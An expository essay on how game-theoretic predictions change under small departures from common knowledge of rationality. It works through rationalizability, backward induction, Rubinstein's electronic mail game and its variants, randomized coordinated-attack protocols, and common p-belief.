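# When game-theoretic predictions break under small departures from common knowledge of rationality

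## Common knowledge, rationality and what counts as a discontinuity

Game theory is the study of decisions in which each person's result depends on others' choices as well as their own. To predict what people will do, a theorist normally assumes that they know the situation and choose sensibly given what they believe. The theorist also assumes that everyone knows these two things, that everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Few theorists think this endless chain is literally true of real people. Theorists hope that it is close enough to true, and that a prediction which follows exactly from the assumptions will hold approximately when the assumptions do.

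In many games, the prediction still holds after a very small departure from the assumptions. But such a departure can overturn the prediction in other games, such as the electronic mail game, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989, and a prisoner's dilemma that the same two players repeat a fixed number of times.

### Games, equilibria and rationalizable actions

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), Ann picks a row of a table and Bob picks a column at the same time, and the cell where they meet shows their payoffs.

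| | Bob plays l | Bob plays c | Bob plays r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays x** | Ann 3, Bob 3 | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| **Ann plays y** | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 3, Bob 3 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| **Ann plays z** | Ann 0, Bob 4 | Ann 0, Bob 0 | Ann 4, Bob 0 |

A player is rational, in the technical sense, if she chooses an action that maximises her own expected payoff given her beliefs, even if those beliefs are foolish. This definition still rules out some actions. For example, Bob gets more from l than from r whatever Ann does (3 against 0, 1 against 0, 4 against 0), so r cannot be his best choice under any belief.

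Ruling out Ann's action z takes one more step. It is excellent if Bob plays r and worthless otherwise. If Ann knows Bob's payoffs and knows that he is rational, she can rule out r, and then x beats z against both of his remaining actions. No further actions can be eliminated, because x is Ann's best reply to l and y is her best reply to c, while l is Bob's best reply to x and c is his best reply to y. The four surviving actions are the rationalizable ones. Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, state that an action is rationalizable exactly when there is some model of the players' beliefs in which rationality is common knowledge and the player takes that action.

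A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own action. The example has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, (x, l) and (y, c). The combination (x, c) is not an equilibrium, and it gives each player a payoff of only 1, yet both its actions are rationalizable. Ann may play x because she expects l, while Bob plays c because he expects y. Both reason correctly from their beliefs, but each is wrong about what the other will do. So common knowledge of rationality does not by itself guarantee a Nash equilibrium. Halpern and Moses also point to a 1995 result of Aumann and Brandenburger that players can be at a Nash equilibrium without common knowledge of rationality.

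### Backward induction

When players move in turn, the usual method is backward induction, which solves a game from its last move to its first, assuming rational choice at each move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells an early example, David Hume's story of two farmers. Alan's corn ripens before Fiona's, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. Once Alan's corn is in, he has nothing to gain from helping Fiona. She foresees this and does not help him, so both lose corn they could have saved.

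Each further move requires another layer of knowledge. In the same entry, Alan and Fiona play a four-move game in which they take turns to stop or pass. If both always pass, each gets 3; if Alan stops at the first move, each gets 1. Fiona would stop at the fourth move because she gets more by stopping. Alan would stop at the third if he knows that Fiona is rational. Fiona would stop at the second if she knows that Alan knows this. Alan stops at the first if he knows that Fiona knows that he knows that she is rational. Cristina Bicchieri proved in 1993 that a finite amount of such knowledge is enough: each mover must be rational, know the game, and know what the next mover will know.

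It is less clear whether *common* knowledge of rationality suffices for backward induction. Suppose Fiona does get the second move. If rationality was common knowledge, Alan should have stopped, so his pass contradicts something she thought she knew, and it is unclear what she should now expect of him. Bicchieri and others conclude that the argument can fail with too much mutual knowledge as well as with too little. Defenders reply that only the rest of the game matters, not past moves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic game theory, the two camps hold different views of how players should revise their beliefs after a surprise. The disagreement is substantial because backward induction in a long game consists largely of claims about moves that nobody is supposed to make.

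The distinction between rationality and common knowledge of rationality matters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a rational player defects in a single round without needing any belief about the opponent. Over ten rounds, both players defect in the tenth, so nothing done in the ninth can influence the tenth, and they defect in the ninth too, and so on back to the first. This argument requires beliefs about the opponent's rationality, nested more deeply the further back it goes.

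### Knowledge to order n, and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge of order 1 if everyone knows it. It is mutual knowledge of order 2 if, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on for higher orders. Common knowledge is mutual knowledge of every order. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives a small example in which the difference is easy to compute. It has two players and six possible states of the world. Each player sees only which group of states the true state belongs to. Let A be the fact that the state is 3 or higher.

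| True state | Player 1 considers possible | Player 2 considers possible | Status of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | false |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4 | only player 2 knows it |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 3, 4 | mutual knowledge of order 1 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 5 | mutual knowledge of order 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | common knowledge |

At state 5 both players know A, and both know that both know it, but player 1 does not know that player 2 knows that player 1 knows A. Player 1 cannot exclude state 4; at state 4 player 2 could not exclude state 3; and at state 3 player 1 could not exclude states 1 and 2, where A is false. Liang pictures an ant that can walk within a group of states that one player cannot tell apart, and can switch to the other player's grouping at any state. The ant can get from state 5 to state 1 but cannot leave state 6, so A is common knowledge at state 6 and not at state 5.

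A gap at a high level of mutual knowledge can change what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge describes a barbecue where some diners have sauce on their faces, and each can see every face except their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly, waiting for the messy diners to clean up. If k diners are messy, nobody moves for k − 1 rings, and at ring k all k reach for a napkin. With ten messy diners, the announced fact was already mutual knowledge of order 9. Without the announcement, though, no diner could ever work out that their own face was dirty, however often the bell rang, because the deduction starts from what a single messy diner would learn from the cook.

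Public announcements of this kind are the usual reason for thinking that people sometimes have common knowledge, since everyone hears the cook and can see that everyone else does too. The philosopher Harvey Lederman disputed this in 2018. Suppose two people look at a mast that is 300 cm tall. Because eyesight is imprecise, the first must allow that it may look 299 cm tall to the second. If it did, the second would have to allow that it may look 298 cm tall to the first. After about two hundred such steps the chain reaches 100 cm, so the two lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than that. Daniel Immerman replied that the chain breaks whenever people know of a gap in the possible heights. If Lederman is right, exact common knowledge never occurs, and a prediction that assumes it is useful only if it also holds when common knowledge is merely approximate.

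### Types, and two assumptions that are easy to run together

Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs are awkward to write down one level at a time. In 1967–68, John Harsanyi solved this by giving each player a type, which is a full description of the player's payoffs and beliefs, including beliefs about the other players' types. In the six-state example, each group of states that player 1 can observe corresponds to one type. Suppose the six states are equally likely and player 1 observes "1, 2 or 3". Player 1 then gives A a probability of one third, and thinks it two thirds likely that player 2 is certain A is false and one third likely that player 2 is certain A is true. One can work out the higher levels in the same way.

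A player's type can include doubt about the payoffs or about whether the players are rational. To drop z, Ann had to know both that r is bad for Bob and that Bob avoids what is bad for him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists who study games of incomplete information conventionally allow only doubt about payoffs, so every type maximises and is certain that the others do. The electronic mail game follows this convention, relaxing common knowledge of the payoffs but keeping common knowledge of rationality. Reputation models do the reverse by allowing a small chance that a player is a committed type, who follows a fixed rule such as "cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move", whatever the payoffs.

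The distinction between a committed type and a rational type with unusual payoffs is partly a matter of description. Harsanyi held that all uncertainty about the structure of a game reduces to uncertainty about payoffs, and one can redescribe a committed type as a rational player who likes following its rule. The difference still matters to an opponent, because a rational type with unusual payoffs may respond to what it expects others to do, while a committed type follows its rule regardless of what anyone expects.

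### What a discontinuity is

Small doubts are often harmless. Suppose Ann is not sure that Bob will avoid r, because she may have his payoffs wrong or he may not be rational. Her best choice can be z only if she gives r a probability of at least 4/11, about 36 per cent. Below that, x or y does better whatever she thinks about l and c, so a one per cent doubt does not make z worth choosing.

In a decision that involves only one person, a small error does little harm for a more general reason. Suppose we replace Bob with a weighted coin that lands on l with probability 0.49 and on c otherwise. Ann's expected payoff is 1 + 2p from x and 3 − 2p from y, where p is the probability of l, so she should choose y and expect 2.02. If she wrongly believes that p is 0.51, she will choose x, and her true expected payoff will be 1.98, a loss of 0.04. Expected payoffs are averages weighted by probabilities,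 so a small change in the probabilities can lead her to the wrong action only where the right one was barely better. This argument relies on the coin not reacting. Bob has beliefs about Ann, and if a small change in the information changes his action as well as hers, the loss need not be small.

Let ε be the size of the departure from the assumptions, with ε = 0 when they hold exactly, and let P(ε) be the set of outcomes that a given solution concept allows. There is a discontinuity when P(0), the prediction at the limit, differs from the limit of the predictions P(ε) as ε shrinks to zero.

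P(0) can differ from P(ε) for small ε in two ways. First, an outcome may belong to P(0) while nothing in P(ε) comes near it, however small ε is. The equilibrium with successful coordination in the electronic mail game disappears in this way. Second, an outcome may be possible for every positive ε but missing from P(0). *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) gives an example in which player 1 can stop a game at once, player 2 can stop it next, and player 1 then has a second chance. Under common belief in the payoffs, a version of rationalizability for sequential games predicts that player 1 stops immediately. Along a sequence of models that approaches this common belief, the same concept allows a stop at any of the three points. In the first case, the outcome a forecaster relies on may not be possible under the perturbation, and in the second, her single forecast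 leaves out other possible outcomes.

All this depends on what ε measures. One natural measure of closeness is the order to which mutual knowledge holds, so that state 5 is nearer to common knowledge than state 4, and order 1,000 is nearer still. Another is the prior probability of an unusual type: one in a thousand, say, that the opponent is committed to a rule. These are quite different quantities. At state 5 both players are certain of A and certain that both are certain, and doubt enters only at the third level. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a committed opponent, doubt is there from the start, since neither player strictly knows even that the other is rational, but at that first level it is tiny. A departure can therefore be slight by one measure and considerable by the other. (Common p-belief, which asks for belief with probability at least p at every level, gives a third.)

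The order in which limits are taken also matters, because these problems usually contain two quantities that go to extremes. If each confirmation in a chain gets through with probability 1 − ε, the chance that n in a row arrive is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one per cent, ten arrive about 90 per cent of the time, and a thousand arrive about four times in 100,000. The chance of success approaches 1 if ε shrinks while n is fixed, but approaches 0 if n grows while ε is fixed. Common knowledge requires every n, so players may not be close to having it even when almost no messages go astray. Repeated games have the same structure, with the probability of a committed type and the number of rounds as the two quantities. For a fixed number of rounds, making committed types rare enough restores the prediction of backward induction. But a long enough game can undo that prediction if the probability of such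 types is fixed, however low it is.

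## The electronic mail game, step by step

The electronic mail game is closely related to an older puzzle about two generals. Their divisions are on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack together they win, but a division that attacks alone will lose disastrously. Because of thick fog, the generals can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp, and he may never arrive. Lederman's *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2017) tells the story this way. Computer scientists call it the coordinated attack problem. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) traces it to a 1975 paper on network communications and to Jim Gray's formal version of 1978, and describes it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

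The proof works backwards from the last message. Suppose the generals had a plan under which neither ever attacks alone and both attack once a certain number of messages have got through. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if the message fails, because otherwise the sender would sometimes attack alone. So the generals can drop the last message from the plan. The same argument removes the message before it, and so on, until the generals attack without communicating at all. They would then also attack on days when one of them has seen that an attack is hopeless.

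Lederman states the problem in terms of belief. Suppose each general attacks only if he believes that the other will, and that they commonly believe this about each other. If they attack, each believes that the other is attacking, each believes that the other believes this, and so on. Messages never produce this common belief, because the latest one is always unconfirmed. The generals therefore never attack, even after seventeen messages in Lederman's example, and he regards this as a paradox.

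Rubinstein's 1989 game gives the players probabilities and payoffs, so they can weigh a likely victory against an unlikely disaster and accept some risk if the odds are good, as a real commander would. They still fail to coordinate, which suggests that the generals' problem is not simply too much caution.

### The game

Two players, Row and Column, each choose between a safe action A and a risky action B. A fair coin toss determines whether they play game GA or game GB. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

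| | GA: Column plays A | GA: Column plays B | GB: Column plays A | GB: Column plays B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| **Row plays B** | −2, 0 | −2, −2 | −2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Choosing A always yields a payoff of 0. Choosing B always yields −2 in GA. In GB, it yields 1 if the other player also chooses B and −2 otherwise. If p is the probability that the other player chooses B in GB, the expected payoff from B is p − 2(1 − p), which is at least 0 only when p is at least 2/3. So a player can reasonably choose B in GB without being certain that the other player will, as long as the odds are at least two to one.

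The table above uses Lederman's payoffs. In Rubinstein's version, the players can also coordinate on B in both games, as Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2015) note in *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game*. They can't do this with Lederman's payoffs because B is never worth playing in GA.

Only Row learns which game the coin has selected. If it is GB, Row's computer sends a message to Column's computer. Each computer replies to every message it receives, so the exchange continues until a message fails to arrive. Each message fails with probability ε, independently of the others. The players have no control over the messages. When the exchange stops, each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses A or B.

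With ε = 0.1, the first few possibilities are as follows.

| Messages sent (Row, Column) | Game | Probability | Row cannot exclude | Column cannot exclude | Knowledge that the game is GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | GA | 0.5 | only (0, 0) | (1, 0) | false |
| (1, 0) | GB | 0.05 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | only Row knows |
| (1, 1) | GB | 0.045 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | mutual, order 1 |
| (2, 1) | GB | 0.0405 | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | mutual, order 2 |
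| (2, 2) | GB | 0.03645 | (2, 1) | (3, 2) | mutual, order 3 |

Each message that arrives adds one order of mutual knowledge. When the game is GB, an average of (1 − ε)/ε messages arrive, which is nine here. But GB never becomes common knowledge, however long the exchange lasts, because the ant in Liang's picture of common knowledge can walk from any state in this table back to (0, 0), where the game is GA.

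### The induction

If Row has sent no message, the game is GA and Row plays A.

Suppose Column has sent no message, which means that she has received none. Either the game is GA, or it is GB and Row's first message failed. The prior probabilities are 0.5 and 0.05, so Column gives GA a probability of 10/11. She knows that Row plays A there. Even if she were sure that Row would play B in the other case, B would bring her at most

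(10/11)(−2) + (1/11)(1) = −19/11, or about −1.73.

So Column plays A.

Now suppose Row has sent one message and has heard nothing back. Row knows that the game is GB. Either the message failed, in which case Column has sent nothing and plays A, or it arrived and her reply failed. Imagine 100 exchanges that start with Row's first message. It fails in 10 of them and arrives in 90. In 9 of those 90 the reply fails, and in the other 81 Row hears back. Row is in one of the 19 silent cases, and in 10 of these the message never arrived. So Row gives a probability of 10/19 to Column's having received nothing. B therefore brings at most

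(10/19)(−2) + (9/19)(1) = −11/19, or about −0.58,

and Row plays A despite knowing that B would be better for both.

Row's doubt in this step comes mostly from the missing confirmation. Before listening for a reply, Row would have put the chance that Column had the message at 90 per cent, well above the required two thirds. Replies normally come, so silence is strong evidence that either the original message or the reply was lost. The original is slightly more likely to have been lost, because a reply can be lost only if the original arrived.

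Column is in a similar position after sending one message. She knows that the game is GB and that Row knows it, but she doesn't know whether her reply arrived. If it failed, Row has sent only one message and, by the previous step, plays A. If it arrived, Row's second message failed. The odds are again 10 to 9 that the first failure occurred, so Column plays A. Row must then play A after sending two messages, and the same reasoning extends to any number of messages.

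For any ε, a player who has sent at least one message gives probability

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε)

to the possibility that the last message failed. This is always more than one half. If the argument has already shown that the other player chooses A in that case, B brings at most

(−2 + (1 − ε))/(2 − ε) = −(1 + ε)/(2 − ε),

which is always negative. So both players choose A whatever the number on their screens. Each step uses one more layer of the assumption that the players are rational and know it of each other. (Lederman escapes the conclusion by relaxing that assumption, which is a different departure from the one studied here.)

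The exact payoffs and probabilities matter little. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Rubinstein's Proof*, use payoffs of 2 and −4 and give the two games probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. With these values, a player who has sent at least one message expects less than −1 from playing B and 0 from playing A.

### Less noise does not help

It is natural to hope that the problem disappears as the messages become more reliable. The next table shows what happens.

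| ε | Average order of mutual knowledge in GB | Belief that one's last message failed | Upper bound on B's payoff in the inductive step | Expected payoff of each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.526 | −0.579 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.503 | −0.508 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.500 | −0.501 | 0 |

If the game were common knowledge, the players could choose A in GA and B in GB, and each would expect (1/2)(0) + (1/2)(1) = 1/2. With any positive ε, each gets 0. In the notation of the previous section, coordination on B belongs to P(0), but nothing in P(ε) is close to it.

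The table also shows why greater reliability does not help the players coordinate on B. It makes the exchange longer but barely changes each player's uncertainty at the end. The exchange always stops because a message failed, and a player waiting for an answer always thinks it slightly more likely than not that their own last message was the one that failed. As reliability increases, that belief falls towards one half, but the player would choose B only if it fell to one third. The players are very close to common knowledge of GB when closeness is measured by the order of mutual knowledge, but far from it when measured by common p-belief.

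### A smaller penalty, or fewer confirmations

The two-thirds requirement comes from the size of the penalty. Suppose that playing B alone in GB costs c instead of 2, and leave GA as it is. Row, having sent one message, can now get up to

(1 − ε − c)/(2 − ε)

from B. This is negative only if c is greater than 1 − ε. Below that, the induction stops at its third step, and there is an equilibrium in which a player chooses B after sending at least one message. With ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5, Row expects 4/19 from B after one unanswered message, even though Column has probably received nothing. Over the whole game, Row expects 0.425 and Column 0.45, and both figures approach 1/2 as ε shrinks. Always playing A remains an equilibrium too, so a low penalty makes coordination possible without guaranteeing it.

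As ε becomes negligible, the dividing line is a penalty of 1. With a smaller penalty, B is the risk-dominant action in GB, meaning the best choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to play A or B. Risk dominance matters here because a player who gets no reply faces nearly even odds.

Now restore the penalty of 2 and remove the confirmations. Row's computer sends one message in GB, Column's computer never replies, and both players know this. Suppose Row plays B in GB and Column plays B if the message arrives. On receiving it, Column is certain that Row is playing B, so she is happy to do the same. Without it, she thinks GA very likely and plays A. Row knows that the message arrives with probability 1 − ε and expects

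(1 − ε)(1) + ε(−2) = 1 − 3ε

from B. This is at least 0 when ε is no more than 1/3. With ε = 0.1, Row expects 0.7, and the players coordinate on B in nine out of ten plays of GB.

Without the confirmation system, the players coordinate on B with very little mutual knowledge. When the message arrives, both know that the game is GB, but Row does not know that Column knows. In the original game, players with a hundred times as many orders of mutual knowledge choose A. Coordination therefore requires Row to be confident enough that Column will play B, and does not depend on how many orders of mutual knowledge the players have. Row is more confident without the confirmation system because Row expects no reply and so has no reason to worry when none arrives.

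The same reasoning applies to any limit on the number of messages. Suppose the computers stop after N messages. The sender of message N expects no reply and so thinks it arrived with probability 1 − ε. A player who stops hearing back earlier is in the position of the players in Rubinstein's game and chooses A. If ε is no more than 1/3, there is an equilibrium in which each player chooses B after receiving every message they could have received. De Jaegher (2007) proves this for a general limit in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game*. Both players choose B only if all N messages arrive, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ in GB.

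| Limit on messages | Chance that both play B in GB, ε = 0.1 | Chance that both play B in GB, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |
| none | 0 | 0 |

This is the best the players can achieve at each limit. Noise reduces coordination in all of these cases, and every extra automatic confirmation makes coordination less likely, but it fails completely only when the confirmations can go on for ever, as in Rubinstein's game. As Grafenhofer and Kuhle mention, Rubinstein himself pointed out that a technical limit on the number of messages could bring other equilibria back.

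Even endless confirmation need not prevent coordination on B if the replies are much less reliable than the messages they confirm. De Jaegher and Rosenkranz (2009), in *Three is a crowd*, credit this observation to Dimitri (2004). Suppose that Row's messages fail one time in a hundred and Column's one time in ten. After one unanswered message, Row thinks that Column has received it with probability 0.099/0.109, or about 91 per cent, since silence most likely means that Column's reply was lost. Row's expected payoff from B is then about 0.72. The induction stops, and there is an equilibrium in which each player chooses B after sending one message. This equilibrium survives if both failure rates shrink towards zero in the same proportion. So Rubinstein's result depends on what looked like a simplifying assumption, that messages in the two directions are about equally reliable.

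### A mediator

*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) replaces the exchange with a mediator who informs the two players symmetrically. To illustrate with the payoffs used here, suppose the mediator knows the game and, if it is GB, sends one message to each player. Each message fails independently with probability ε, and neither player confirms receipt. A player who receives a message believes with probability 1 − ε that the other has too, so the expected payoff from B is again 1 − 3ε if each plays B on receipt. The players coordinate on B in GB with probability (1 − ε)², or 81 per cent when ε is 0.1.

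Neither player ever knows that the other knows the game. The paper concludes that attention should go to the communication protocol and to how the channel's reliability compares with the payoffs, since the depth of interactive knowledge is not the major issue. The examples above support this, at least for the electronic mail game.

### When the players choose whether to write

In Rubinstein's game, computers send confirmations automatically, but people usually decide when to reply. *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (Binmore and Samuelson, 2001) makes communication voluntary and costly. The resulting game has several equilibria. In one, the players ignore messages. In another, the informed player sends a single message, and the two coordinate whenever it arrives. Neither player expects a reply, so the lack of one doesn't indicate whether the message arrived.

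The game also has equilibria with longer strings of messages. If Column will not act without a second message from Row, Row has to send it, even though both would be better off if Column required fewer messages. Binmore and Samuelson apply a test of evolutionary stability, which asks roughly whether a population that plays an equilibrium can resist newcomers who play something else. The test eliminates the equilibrium in which players ignore messages, but not those with long exchanges. De Jaegher and Rosenkranz connect this with advice that Geanakoplos drew from the electronic mail game in 1992, that institutions may need strict rules of communication, such as a military rule that fighter pilots confirm each message exactly once.

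De Jaegher's 2007 paper suggests that two people can manage without such a rule. In Binmore and Samuelson's game, a player can send a confirmation only after receiving a message. De Jaegher lets players send one at any time, truthfully or not. In his example, Rowena knows that a good film is on and invites Colin to the cinema, and Colin confirms. In one equilibrium, he will go only if she then confirms his confirmation. Suppose that Rowena skips the invitation and sends only that last message. Colin then receives a confirmation of a message he never sent. The sensible interpretation is that she wants to meet him, not that she is cheating, because she would have had no reason to go to the trouble of sending a message if she planned to stay at home. If he therefore goes, the earlier messages were unnecessary, and the equilibrium that required them breaks down. Only equilibria with at most one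 confirmation survive this kind of reasoning, and the longer ones also fail a test of evolutionary stability.

Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, is more pessimistic. He finds that coordination still fails when messages are timed more realistically, and says the failure "may be robust" to strategic decisions about whether to communicate. His result need not contradict Binmore and Samuelson's, because their game also has an equilibrium without coordination. The case for dismissing that equilibrium depends on how much one trusts the refinement that eliminates it.

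### More than two players

Refinements help less in larger groups. De Jaegher and Rosenkranz study a game in which one player learns of an opportunity and everyone must act together for anyone to benefit. Messages are again voluntary. One arrangement is a chain, in which the informed player writes to a second, who writes to a third, until the last writes back to the first. This takes N messages for N players. In another, the informed player writes to each of the others and waits for each to confirm, which takes 2(N − 1) messages. If there are ten players and one message in a hundred fails, all the necessary messages arrive about 90 per cent of the time in the chain and about 83 per cent of the time in the other arrangement.

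All the players would be better off with the chain, but they can get stuck in the other equilibrium. With two players, Rowena could signal a change of plan because Colin noticed an unexpected message. Here, the informed player would have to switch by writing to only one person, who would be expecting that message anyway and could not see that the others had received nothing. De Jaegher and Rosenkranz conclude that large groups need rules about who talks to whom, whereas pairs do not.

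Morris likewise finds that coordination can fail among several players who meet publicly in groups but never all together. Two later papers describe exceptions. *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game* (Coles and Shorrer, 2012) shows that players can act after a minimum number of confirmations if the arrivals of different messages are sufficiently correlated. The correlation makes one player's messages effectively stronger than the others', much as unequal failure rates do for two players. *Beneficial long communication in the multiplayer electronic mail game* (De Jaegher, 2015) shows that making more confirmations available can raise the chance of collective action in a larger group, because the players may settle on requiring only a few of them. For two players with automatic confirmations, making more available always lowers that chance.

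### Seeing what the other player has received

Players in Rubinstein's game learn about each other only through the messages. Grafenhofer and Kuhle point out that people often have other evidence. A general might see his messenger cross the first valley safely, or see someone enter the other camp.

They model this by giving each player a glimpse of how many messages the other has received. The glimpse is correct with probability 1 − ψ and one too high with probability ψ. The confirmations continue without limit, as before. If ψ is small enough, there are equilibria in which both players choose B. In the simplest of these, Row chooses B after receiving one confirmation. Column chooses B when she has received Row's first message and her glimpse indicates that her confirmation reached Row. With the payoffs used here and a small ε, this is an equilibrium as long as ψ is less than about one third.

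The glimpse gives Column better evidence than the silence at the end of the exchange. If the glimpse indicates that her confirmation arrived, the chance that it did not is close to ψ instead of just over one half. It helps that Row relies mainly on the messages and Column on the glimpse, because this makes Row's behaviour easier for Column to predict. Still, it remains an equilibrium for both players always to play A. If Row is sure that Column will play A, no amount of information about her messages makes B worthwhile.

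### Randomised protocols

Computer scientists studying coordinated attack wanted a rule that machines could follow, with a guarantee that holds however badly the network behaves. The backward proof shows that no deterministic rule can guarantee agreement, but Varghese and Lynch showed in 1996 that a randomized rule can make disagreement unlikely. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum analyse this method.

Suppose two machines send each other a message in each of R rounds. An adversary decides in advance which messages will fail. The first machine secretly picks a whole number k from 1 to R, with each equally likely, and includes it in its messages. Each machine also tracks an information level, which starts at 0. When a machine receives a message reporting the other's level, it sets its own to one more than that. At the end, a machine attacks if it has k, its level is at least k, and it has a record that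 both machines initially favoured attacking.

For example, let R be 10. If everything arrives in the first four rounds, both machines reach level 4. In round five, the adversary lets the second machine's message through and blocks the first machine's, and nothing arrives after that. The first machine is now at level 5 and the second is still at level 4. They disagree if k is 5. If k is 4 or less, both attack, and if it is 6 or more, neither does. The levels never differ by more than one, so at most one value of k makes the machines disagree. The adversary cannot see k, so it succeeds with probability at most 1/R, or one in ten here.

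No protocol can do better, because Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that the worst-case chance of disagreement is at least 1/R, improving on Varghese and Lynch's earlier lower bound of 1/(R + 1). Their proof uses a chain of situations in which each situation looks the same as the next to one of the machines. At one end no messages arrive and a machine must attack with probability 0, while at the other it has received every message and must attack with probability 1. If the chance of disagreement is never more than ε, the probability of attacking can rise by at most ε at each of the R steps, so ε must be at least 1/R.

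The chain resembles Rubinstein's induction, but its conclusion is milder because the machines' behaviour may change gradually along it and a small risk of failure is allowed. Longer communication reduces the guaranteed risk, to one per cent after a hundred rounds. The machines follow the rule whatever happens, so the result does not show that a player who cared about the payoffs, and could reconsider after learning k, would want to follow it.

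## Which kinds of almost common knowledge keep predictions stable

Players in the electronic mail game can have mutual knowledge of a very high order and still lack the 2/3 confidence that B requires. A useful measure of closeness to common knowledge therefore has to track the players' confidence at every level of belief about belief.

### Common p-belief

A player p-believes a fact if she gives it a probability of at least p. The fact is common p-belief if both players p-believe it, both p-believe that both p-believe it, and so on without end. Liang contrasts two ways of falling short of common knowledge. Players in the electronic mail game have "almost-common" knowledge after many messages, which is complete up to some level and then stops. Common p-belief is common "almost-knowledge", which continues through every level but leaves the players slightly unsure at each one.

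*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) defines common p-belief in a way that avoids checking infinitely many levels of belief one at a time. An event is p-evident if every player gives it a probability of at least p whenever it happens. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened, and every player gives the fact a probability of at least p whenever that event happens.

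Liang's six-state example shows how common p-belief differs from counting levels of mutual knowledge. At state 5, the fact A (that the state is 3 or higher) is mutual knowledge of order 2. Player 1 cannot tell state 5 from state 4, so if all the states are equally likely, A is common p-belief at state 5 only for p up to 1/2. If state 5 is instead ninety-nine times as likely as state 4, the order of mutual knowledge is still 2, because the players can rule out only the same states as before. But A is now common 0.99-belief at state 5, because the event "the state is 5" is 0.99-evident: when it occurs, player 2 is certain of it and player 1 assigns it probability 0.99.

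### Monderer and Samet's theorem

*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) states the theorem for a game with finitely many players and actions. If the game with commonly known payoffs has a strict equilibrium, meaning one in which each player would lose by switching alone, then there is some p below 1 such that the players can still play this equilibrium whenever the payoffs are common p-belief.

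The argument is short for GB. Suppose that some event F is 2/3-evident and happens only when the game is GB. Let each player choose B whenever they give F a probability of at least 2/3. If F has happened, the game is GB and the other player is choosing B as well. The expected payoff from B is therefore at least

(2/3)(1) + (1/3)(−2) = 0,

even if everything goes wrong when F has not happened. Players who are less sure of F do whatever suits them best, and the result is an equilibrium in which both play B whenever F happens.

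The electronic mail game has no such event. Take any candidate for F that contains only states in which the game is GB, and look at the state in it with the fewest messages. One of the players cannot tell this state from the one before it, which lies outside F. As in the induction, she gives the earlier state a probability of at least 1/(2 − ε), so she gives F at most

(1 − ε)/(2 − ε).

This value is 0.474 when ε is 0.1 and 0.497 when ε is 0.01. It is always below 1/2, and B needs 2/3. GB becomes common p-belief for p up to this value as soon as the first message arrives, but further messages never raise the value. As the noise vanishes, the highest attainable p approaches 1/2, but it is 1 when there is no noise at all (Liang sets the question of this limit as an exercise).

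The same comparison explains why a smaller penalty helped. If the penalty for playing B alone is 0.5, a player needs a confidence of only 1/3, which is achievable in the e-mail exchange. It also explains why a single message without confirmation worked. Morris and Shin show that in that case GB is common (1 − ε)-belief once the message arrives. With ε at 0.1, one message produces common 0.9-belief, while an exchange with endless confirmations never produces more than common 0.474-belief.

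Morris (1999) points out in *Approximate common knowledge revisited* that extra information can therefore do harm. Suppose that GB has a prior probability of 0.99 and neither player learns anything more. GB is common 0.99-belief, and if both play B, each expects 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97. Now suppose that Row learns which game it is and the e-mail system is switched on with ε = 0.01. If Column receives nothing, she gives GA a probability of 0.01/0.0199, or about one half, and plays A. The induction follows from this step, and both players expect 0.

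### When players need common p-belief

Morris and Shin emphasise that common p-belief matters only for players who act in their own interests and cannot bind themselves in advance. Suppose that in the original e-mail system, with ε at 0.1, Row is ordered to play B in every GB and Column is ordered to play B after receiving at least one message. If both obey, they coordinate in 90 per cent of plays of GB. Column is happy to obey, but Row is tempted to disobey after one unanswered message, because B then has an expected payoff of −0.58.

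This temptation comes from a conflict of interest: if Column plays B alone, only she is penalized. Suppose instead that both players get −2 when only one of them plays B in GB. After one unanswered message, Row still expects −0.58 from B, but now expects (9/19)(−2), or about −0.95, from A because Column may already be committed to B, so Row willingly obeys the order.

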